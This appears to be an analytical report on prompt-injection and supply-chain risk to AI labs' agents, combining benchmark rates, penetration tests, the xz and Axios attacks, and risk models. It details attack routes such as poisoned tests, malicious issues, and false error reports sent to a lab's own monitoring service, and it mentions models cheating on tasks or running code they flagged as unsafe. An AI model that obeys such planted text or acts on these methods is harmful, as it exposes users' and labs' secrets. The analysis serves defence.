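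The same model can resist planted instructions well in one setting and poorly in another. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 followed them in 0.45 percent of coding attempts and 29.7 percent of browser attempts. The attackers may account for some of that gap, since an automated tool produced the coding attacks and professional testers wrote the browser ones. VentureBeat found a similar split in Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. No attack worked in 200 coding attempts, but on a graphical interface the success rate rose from 17.8 percent on one attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent.

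A model looks safer when tested on a fixed list of old attacks than against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic points out that a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones. Anthropic's coding attacker learns from its failures, but Anthropic trained it against an earlier set of models before using it to test the newest. If that set included Opus 4.8, part of Opus 5's advantage comes from the attacker having trained against Opus 4.8 and not Opus 5, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 would succeed more often against it.

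Changes in the attacks also make it hard to track progress over time. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4 percent with its improved safeguards. The rate for the later Opus 4.8 was 31.5 percent, presumably because the test got harder.

Other developers had published less by mid-2026. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included a single score, which covered known attacks on connectors. Google's documents for Gemini 3 included no injection result, and Meta offered a public benchmark of 97 tasks.

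Public figures for newer models are even more limited. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. The model also refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated, which matters if a planted instruction reaches the agent as the user's own message.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* covers a tracker that Gray Swan runs and says it funds itself. Across 15 different attacks, the chance of compromise was 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and slightly higher for Claude models. It was much higher for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3 percent, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives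 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tracker's 0.8 percent figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra measures how often the model cheats on its assigned task, not how often injection succeeds.

All these figures are for released models. Labs' internal agents may use different models, instructions and safeguards, so applying the rates to them is an inference.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Opus 4.7, with p = 0.1 percent and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent.

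Anthropic reports 5 to 6 percent. Rounding could explain the whole difference, since a true rate of 0.055 percent rounds to 0.1 percent and would give 5.4 percent after 100 independent attempts. The Opus 4.7 figures therefore can't show whether the attempts were independent.

The first row below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports another Gray Swan test. The other rows come from the Opus 5 card.

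| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |

The reported figures are far lower because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's average of 0.54 percent amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded about 7.5 percent of the time in that scenario and never in 200 attempts at each of the other 13. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in either kind of scenario. An attacker would need about 30 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success in the vulnerable one, and might never succeed in the others.

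An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts. That effect may well be present in these tests, but the differences between scenarios outweigh it.

The same problem limits what a score of zero can prove. With auto mode on, Opus 5 resisted all 1,290 browser attempts. If those attempts were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate for attacks was below about 0.23 percent. But if all attempts on the same scenario would have the same result, the test amounts to only 129 observations, and up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios could be vulnerable at the same confidence level.

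### When thousands of copies read the same text

If 5,000 copies of one model read the same planted instruction, and the attack succeeds 0.1 percent of the time on average, about five copies can be expected to act on it. If the copies behave independently, the chance that at least one does so is 99.3 percent.

At the other extreme, all the copies react the same way, so one planted sentence in a thousand works on all 5,000 agents and the rest work on none. The average is still five agents per sentence, but an attacker who plants only one sentence will almost certainly get none.

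Real agents probably fall between these extremes. In the live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, repeated runs always gave the same result, which suggests copies doing the same job behave similarly. Copies doing different jobs have different text in their contexts, so they will vary more.

If copies of a model behave alike, an attacker gains more by finding one instruction that works reliably than by planting many that rarely work, and can search for it by testing a public version of the product. Thousands of harmless encounters with planted instructions are then weak evidence about the next encounter, because they mostly show that those particular instructions didn't work.

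### How the user's request changes the result

An agent's exposure also depends on what its user asks for. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code that steals a secret in 20 real open-source repositories. They varied the task, the phrasing of the request and the extra guidance the agent received, for a total of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. They counted an attack as successful if a dummy server received the secret.

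| The user's request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The highest rate is 5.3 times the lowest, although the paper's abstract gives 4.5 times. The ranking makes sense because the attacker's code was in a test file for every task except installation. An agent told to run the tests runs that file, while an agent fixing a bug may run only a few tests or none. The 45.5 percent therefore measures something different from the rates in Anthropic's card. The agent ran hostile code because its user had asked it to run the tests, and it didn't have to believe or obey any planted sentence to do so.

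Even among agents that had read the planted code, the attack succeeded in 51.3 percent of the test-running jobs and 26.4 percent of the installation jobs. These agents warned the user in 11.3 percent of the test-running jobs and 35.7 percent of the installation jobs. In the repository of Axios, a library that real attackers compromised in March, an agent installing the project examined the configuration file and spotted a suspicious startup command. An agent running the tests treated the planted file as part of the test setup and kept trying to get it to work. The two kinds of job aren't perfectly comparable, because the installation attack was in a different file.

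Very short, vague requests slightly lowered the attacks' success rate. In the example that Zhu and colleagues examine, this was because the agent made only 37 tool calls, compared with 52 for a fuller request, and never reached the poisoned tests. Security rules in the agent's guidance led to more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the agent gave the warning after the code had run.

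Late warnings are still useful if somebody reads them. Even the test-running agents gave a warning in about 8 percent of runs, so an attack that reached a hundred such agents would probably produce several warnings, though the user whose agent ran the code first would already have lost the secret.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted these attacks best, and Codex did worst with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The request to run the tests was the most dangerous in every combination. All the agents worked without human approval and apparently without network limits that would have stopped the secret from leaving.

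### Issues that the user asks the agent to fix

Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* summarises IssueTrojanBench, a July 2026 study by Singh, Yang and Chen. They turned six genuine issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, into 696 malicious versions. The attacker's request was either in the issue itself or in a linked website, a PDF or the hidden data of an image. They ran each version on six combinations of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 runs (66.5 percent).

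*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex Desktop had the worst result, at 79.2 percent. When an attack failed, it was because the model itself refused, not the software around it.

The user had told the agent to resolve the issue, so the agent's job was to do what the issue asked. Bug reports often ask for a new dependency or a changed setting, and a malicious request of this kind looks much like an honest one. An instruction on a web page that is unrelated to the task is easier to recognise. The study also counts an attack as successful once the agent has carried out the unsafe action, even if no stolen data reaches an attacker.

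The figure is less precise than it would be if the 4,176 runs were independent. All the versions derive from six issues, so their results are probably as closely related as those of the repeated attempts in Anthropic's scenarios. The researchers tested GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, all older than Opus 5, and used one wording for the user's request. Promptfoo cautions against treating the rate as typical of real issues or using it to rank vendors.

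### Penetration tests of two proprietary agents

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. A penetration tester needs to find only one way in, whereas a benchmark estimates how often an attack works. The paper gives no success rates, but it shows what a successful attack can lead to.

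The first target was an assistant that ran on open-weight models. Once a project's owner tagged a GitHub issue, the assistant diagnosed it and proposed a fix. When the issue's description of the code disagreed with the actual code, the assistant often treated the description as correct. An outsider could therefore report a made-up error and get the assistant to change its own copy of the project to match. That change then influenced the fix it recommended.

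The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but two of those commands had little-known options for starting other programs. The testers used those options to open a connection from the assistant's machine to their own server. Through that connection, they could reach stored copies of other customers' repositories. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The developers had treated the owner's tag as consent to whatever the assistant did, but the testers could hide their instructions from the owner inside an empty link.

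The second target was a platform where customers built their own agents. The model there identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway, much as Opus 4.8 sometimes did with the altered geopy library.

Anthropic describes its own tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because an outsider normally doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each try. But in the first test, the IBM team found that the assistant posted detailed feedback even when an injection failed. Anyone could use the product, so an attacker could practise repeatedly on a private project and approach the real target only with an attack that already worked. An attacker could do the same with a lab whose internal agents resemble its public ones, though the attack might fail against different internal instructions and tools.

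The testers had the assistant's source code, which sped up their work, but they believe a determined attacker could have learned much the same by using the product.

### Requests that look like normal work

The highest rates come from attacks that ask for something a developer might plausibly want. *CARI* (2026) delivers malicious requests through failing tests, which a coding agent has to read before it can fix them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model more than a year old, carried out 94.7 percent of these requests even after a general warning about prompt injection. It also completed all the legitimate requests that arrived in the same way, so the warning evidently didn't help it distinguish the two.

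An explicit security policy worked better against at least one of the attacks, which collected information about the accounts on the machine. Neither Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5.4-mini carried it out in 15 tries. But the policy also interfered with ordinary work. Sonnet completed only 10 of 15 matching legitimate requests, and GPT-5.4-mini completed one.

This also helps explain why Opus 5 in auto mode resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test but usually failed against Johann Rehberger's malicious archive, which contained no instruction for a probe to detect.

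Small details of the attack and the harness can also change the result. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) planted bad setup instructions in projects and counted how often agents caught them. One attack used a misleading package name. In Claude Code, Opus caught it in all 30 runs, Haiku in 23 and Sonnet in 19. Cursor's agent installed the package in 28 of 30 runs, while Codex and Copilot almost never did. Codex did worse on another attack, which gave a public package the name of a private one. All three of its models installed the package, while Claude Code and Copilot caught it every time.

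No agent in that study followed an instruction that arrived in a program's error message, but the failing-test attack in *CARI* usually worked on Sonnet 4.5. Both attacks reach the agent as output from a program it has just run. A lab therefore can't use one success rate for "program output" or "issues" to decide what an agent may read. It would have to test its own agents on the jobs they do, using attacks that resemble that work, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the harness changes.

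## What a well-resourced attacker could plant and aim

Most of the attacks in published injection tests came from researchers, competition entrants and automated tools. A state attacker could spend years on one lab and work on several routes at once. Those resources would help more on some routes than on others, because a well-funded attacker can win a maintainer's trust but can't make an agent open a particular page.

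### RAND's five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five levels of *operational capacity* (OC), defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
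| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Independent hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal group, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Leading state-backed group |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top state, on its highest priorities |

One country can work at several levels. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. Here, a well-resourced attacker is one that works at OC4 or OC5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for AI data centres, takes its name from RAND's security levels, which match the OC levels.

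The 2024 study covers only the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. It leaves out data poisoning and any prompt injection that doesn't run code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the five levels but covers the theft of research ideas. It lists 44 kinds of attack, including prompts that make a model run code, coding assistants that reveal restricted work, and poisoned training data that later makes a model leak secrets.

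The twenty experts who contributed to the follow-up's workshop in May 2025 rated attacks through software dependencies as highly feasible at every level, even OC1. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where malware arrived in packages that anyone could install. But the ratings may be too high for a well-defended lab, because RAND's method assumes an average technology company with basic security.

Attackers can therefore poison a package without state backing. A state's advantages are more likely to be patience, more precise targeting, and the skill to use whatever access it gains.

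### Package attacks linked to North Korea

Google attributed the March 2026 compromise of Axios to UNC1069, a North Korean group. According to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, it did so because the attackers used a new version of a backdoor known from the group's earlier work and connected through a VPN server the group had used before.

In July 2026 Amazon tied the same attacker to three earlier compromises of npm packages: typo-crypto in March 2025, and debug and chalk in September 2025. MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open-Source Software Attacks* reports that each time the attacker deceived a trusted maintainer and then published a malicious update. Amazon considers the motive financial.

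Amazon has only medium confidence in the link, which rests on similar methods and shared control servers. According to The Insider's *Amazon связала взломы популярных библиотек с открытым кодом с конкретной северокорейской группировкой*, the company thinks the first attack was a trial run because few people downloaded the package. The package's malicious code did nothing until it received a particular input.

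These attributions come from companies. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, refers to the servers behind the attack simply as "cyber threat actor infrastructure". Muncaster (2026), in *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks*, quotes a critic who would leave attribution to governments. The technical evidence is reasonable but not proof, because groups can share or copy tools.

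A second campaign, PolinRider, spread further. SC Media's *North Korean PolinRider supply chain attack targets 108 unique repos* describes how the attackers took over maintainers' accounts, hid code in trusted packages and rewrote the version history to make the changes look old. The security company Socket, which links the campaign to North Korea, had found 162 malicious releases by July 2026. In November, The Hacker News reported a much larger count, of repositories rather than releases, in *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026).

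None of these attackers had to persuade a model to do anything. They wanted credentials and cryptocurrency, so they gained by reaching as many developers as possible. Even so, if Google is right about who compromised Axios, code from a state-linked group has already run inside OpenAI's systems, apparently by chance.

### The xz backdoor

The best-documented slow attack on open-source software used no AI. The compression tool xz comes with most versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer did most of the work on it. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to accept help. By early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

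Two releases of xz, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. Its code was in files that looked like test data, and the step that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public repository. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz, and there the backdoor let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

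RAND lists the case as an example of an attack through outside code. Nobody has publicly identified who ran the account. Many researchers suspected that a state was responsible, but they inferred this from the patience and skill involved.

The attacker worked for more than two years and got five weeks of limited access. The plan might have succeeded if the backdoor had run a little faster, so its failure is weak evidence of how often such attacks fail. The case does show that an attacker can earn a maintainer's authority, which includes the power to change a project's documentation and instruction files as well as its code.

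### The trade-off between reach and secrecy

A compromised popular package reaches a lab quickly, but it also reaches everyone who might expose it. The Insider, citing the security company Wiz, reports that the malicious versions of debug and chalk reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Tenable reports that an automated scanner caught the Axios attack about six minutes after it began. But discovery can be slow, and RAND cites a 2018 case in which malicious code in a popular npm package went unnoticed for nearly two months and 8 million downloads.

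In a simple model, a lab's agents install a package L times a day on average, and somebody exposes the attack planted in it at an average rate of D times a day. If both happen at random, the chance that the attack reaches the lab before anyone exposes it is L / (L + D).

If one installation in 100,000 leads to a public warning, then L and D are both 10 for a package with a million installations a day, ten of them at the lab. The attack has a 50 percent chance of reaching the lab before a warning, and one or the other usually happens within a few hours. For an obscure package with ten installations a day, which the lab installs once every 100 days, L is 0.01 and D is 0.0001. The attack then has a 99 percent chance of reaching the lab first, but the average wait is about 100 days. If the lab never needs the package, L is zero and the attack never reaches it.

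These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a waiting period protects a lab unevenly. If the lab refuses releases less than a day old, the popular attack has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving long enough, while the obscure one almost certainly will.

An attacker can avoid the trade-off by making the attack visible only to its target, which lowers D without lowering L. The xz backdoor did part of this by requiring a key, so nobody but the attacker could use it. NVIDIA's test library stayed inactive outside Codex. Amazon has seen malicious packages that check the user name, the machine's history and details of its cloud account, mainly to avoid being studied.

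Everyone who opens a file containing a planted sentence gets the same text, unless a server chooses which visitors see it. An attacker can word the sentence so that it affects an agent only on certain tasks, but that doesn't hide it from a person or a scanner.

### Comparing the routes

The table compares the routes on six criteria: the cost of planting the text, the chance that a lab's agent reads it, how precisely it can target one lab, the inside knowledge it requires, how long it stays undiscovered, and what the agent that reads it can reach. For packages, reading includes installing. A dagger (†) marks a rating based on judgement because no source measures it for labs.

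| Route | Cost of planting | Chance of being read | Precision | Inside knowledge | Time before discovery | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular package | Medium to high: a deceived maintainer in MeriTalk's account, two years' work for xz | High: OpenAI reported two cases | Low: Axios went to everyone who updated | Low†: download counts are public | Minutes to months: Tenable and RAND give examples of each | High: malware took credentials from OpenAI's repositories |
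| Niche package, repository or plugin | Low: Hall and Engelbrecht needed one small repository | Low†: the agent must come across it | Medium†: it has few other users | Medium†: the attacker must guess what the lab needs | Months†: few people look | High: AI Now's hostile program ran without approval |
| Issue or pull request on a lab's own repository | Very low: Nakibly and Babo note that any account can post | High: Isbarov's workflows started automatically | High: Nakibly and Babo found eight attacks on labs' repositories | Low: Nakibly and Babo found attackers who had read the public workflows | Unclear: hidden text stayed up for months, but someone may have seen it | Low to medium: Khan found a path from triage to release credentials |
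| Documentation or discussion of an outside library | Low for a comment, higher for official pages† | Medium†: agents look up the libraries they use | Low†: other companies' agents read it too | Medium†: published code shows only some libraries | Weeks or more† | High†: a coding agent may have private code open |
| Web page or paper | Low: Zhang's test added as few as 13 words | Low to medium†: Zhang's questions weren't about AI research | Low, unless the server selects visitors, as Paul's site did | Medium†: likely research questions | Often over a year, in Khodayari's crawl | Medium†: a wrong conclusion, or more if the agent has a shell |
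| Scraped data, read by a curation agent | Low†: any page in the crawl will do | Low†: the agent opens only a few pages | Low†: many developers use the same pages | High†: how the pipeline selects pages | Long†: one page among billions | Unknown: labs haven't described these agents |
| Scraped data, used in training | Medium to high: Graf's rates imply 6,300 comments for 250 documents | Low per text: 0.13 percent for a random page in Graf's study | Medium: Hu's trigger was a lab's name in a file path | Medium†: what the lab's filters keep | Possibly years†: Hu's poisoned models scored normally | High†: every copy of the model |
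| Fake error report or log entry | Low: Tenet used a key from a site's public code | Medium†: someone must ask an agent to look | High: each of Tenet's keys belonged to one organisation | Low to medium†: which services the lab uses | Days to weeks†: staff read these reports too | High: Tenet's command ran with the developer's permissions |
| Text that staff paste into chat | Low to write†, but an employee must pass it on | Unknown: Anthropic reports one exposure | High†: the attacker chooses whom to contact | Medium†: what staff would find useful | Days†: colleagues see it too | High: Anthropic's Slack agent opens about 65 percent of pull requests |

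The column on discovery contains the most guesswork, and it probably makes attacks look easier to discover than they are, because the public record includes only attacks that somebody found. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

Money changes some ratings more than others. A well-funded attacker can buy an expired domain that a dataset still lists, pay someone to maintain a library for two years, or practice on a lab's public products until an attack works reliably. But even an OC5 attacker needs an agent to have a reason to read the text, so knowledge of a lab's daily work, perhaps from a former employee, could be more useful than many planted pages.

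### A worked example

The expected number of useful successes is the product of four factors: the number of texts the attacker plants, the average number of times the lab's agents read each one, the share of those reads in which the agent complies, and the share of those cases in which the agent has access to something the attacker wants.

Suppose an attacker plants 200 texts where AI researchers might look, and an agent at the lab reads one in 20 of them once, for ten reads in total. If agents comply 1 percent of the time, and 20 percent of those that comply have useful access, the expected number of useful successes is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.02. The attacker therefore has about a 2 percent chance of a useful success.

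All four inputs are guesses. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Factor | First guess | Plausible range | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts planted | 200 | 50 to 1,000 | 0.005 to 0.1 |
| Reads per text | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 0.002 to 0.2 |
| Compliance | 1% | 0.1% to 50% | 0.002 to 1 |
| Useful access | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.005 to 0.05 |

Whether an agent follows planted instructions matters most, because published attack success rates vary so much between tests. Current Claude models resist nearly all overt attempts at theft, but agents that install projects or fix reported bugs have often run an attacker's code.

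The expected number is about one in 80,000 if all four factors are at the bottom of their ranges and 125 if all are at the top, but neither is likely. If we treat each range as a 90 percent interval around its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, with independent errors, the expected number falls between about 0.0005 and 3. The low end of that interval would be reassuring and the high end alarming, so a single figure for this risk would mean very little.

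The factors may also depend on one another. Labs probably guard their most privileged agents best. If the agents with useful access comply only 0.1 percent of the time, while the average over all agents stays at 1 percent, the expected number drops from 0.02 to 0.002. The number could also rise, because agents that set up software are more likely both to run hostile code and to have a shell.

The calculation also leaves out everyone else who reads the texts. If agents outside the lab read each text 20 times, that makes 4,000 reads. Even if only one read in a thousand leads someone to report the text, the attacker can expect four reports and only 0.02 useful successes.

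An attacker who can aim a text needs far fewer of them. Suppose the attacker sends one false error report to the lab's own monitoring service, with a 50 percent chance that an agent reads it, a 10 percent chance that the agent then complies and a 50 percent chance that this gives useful access. The expected number of successes is 0.025, slightly more than for the 200 scattered texts, and no outsider sees the report. A low rate of attacks on the open web should therefore do little to reassure a defender if strangers can write to the lab's own systems.

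### Does injection give a state anything new?

States already have many ways to spy on a company, so they won't necessarily use injection just because it exists. Whether it matters to them depends partly on whether they want to steal a lab's work or change it.

An agent may have wider access than the employee who uses it, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant can bypass access barriers between teams. They cite CamoLeak, a flaw researchers demonstrated in 2025, in which a prompt injection made GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and cloud keys from private repositories. Security staff at frontier AI companies also told RAND that they worry about poisoned data that makes a model collect secrets and send them out.

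Agents also do much of the work an attacker might want to alter. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it used Claude Opus 4.6 across research, model training and security, with and without a human operator. The company's list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe includes hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and undermining safety research. An outsider who controlled such an agent could try the same things.

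Anthropic considers the risk of sabotage by its own models very low but not negligible. That rating relies partly on evidence that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals of its own. This evidence offers little reassurance against a planted instruction, which would supply the goal, though the company's monitoring and code review would still apply. Small changes to training code or test results could do as much damage as theft, and the lab might build on them for months.

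Sceptics can point to the same RAND workshop, where experts consistently named human intelligence (spying through people) as the highest-priority threat. A researcher can describe a valuable idea in a short conversation. RAND adds that recruiting an employee is less risky than most people assume, because the recruiter can pose as a competitor or a campaigner and never mention a government. States also reuse hacking tools they have already paid for, so another conventional attack costs them little.

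Prompt injection looks unreliable compared with attacks through software packages. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed attacks against Claude Sonnet 5.5, which obeyed none of them and pointed out more than half. Each warning could alert a lab that someone is targeting it and preserve the attacker's exact words for investigators. The North Korean package attacks reached thousands of machines without this risk. There appears to be no public report of a state entering an AI lab through a planted instruction.

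That last point is weaker than it sounds. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Injection is also a new way into labs, and the experts at the 2025 workshop were judging labs that relied on agents much less than labs do now.

The sceptics have the better case on theft. An attacker can steal research secrets through a recruited employee or a poisoned package without relying on a model's mistake, and both methods have worked before. Injection would probably be one step in a larger operation. The Insider reports, for example, that Amazon expects attackers to hide instructions in packages so that AI scanners classify malicious code as safe.

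The evidence on sabotage is inconclusive. RAND's ranking covers the theft of ideas, and its 2024 study excludes tampering with models. An insider could also slip a flaw into training code, but the change would be recorded under that person's name. A hijacked agent's change would look like an ordinary model mistake, at least until someone checked what the agent had read. The attacker's chances would depend on whether reviewers catch subtle flaws in agent-written code, and labs haven't published how often they do.

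Better security against older methods of attack could also make injection relatively more useful to a state. RAND recommends that labs screen new staff, limit who knows what and check outside software, all of which make those older methods harder. At the strictest level, the most sensitive work would take place on networks with no outside connection, which would also stop an agent from fetching a stranger's page. Labs that stop short of that will still have agents that read outside text every day.
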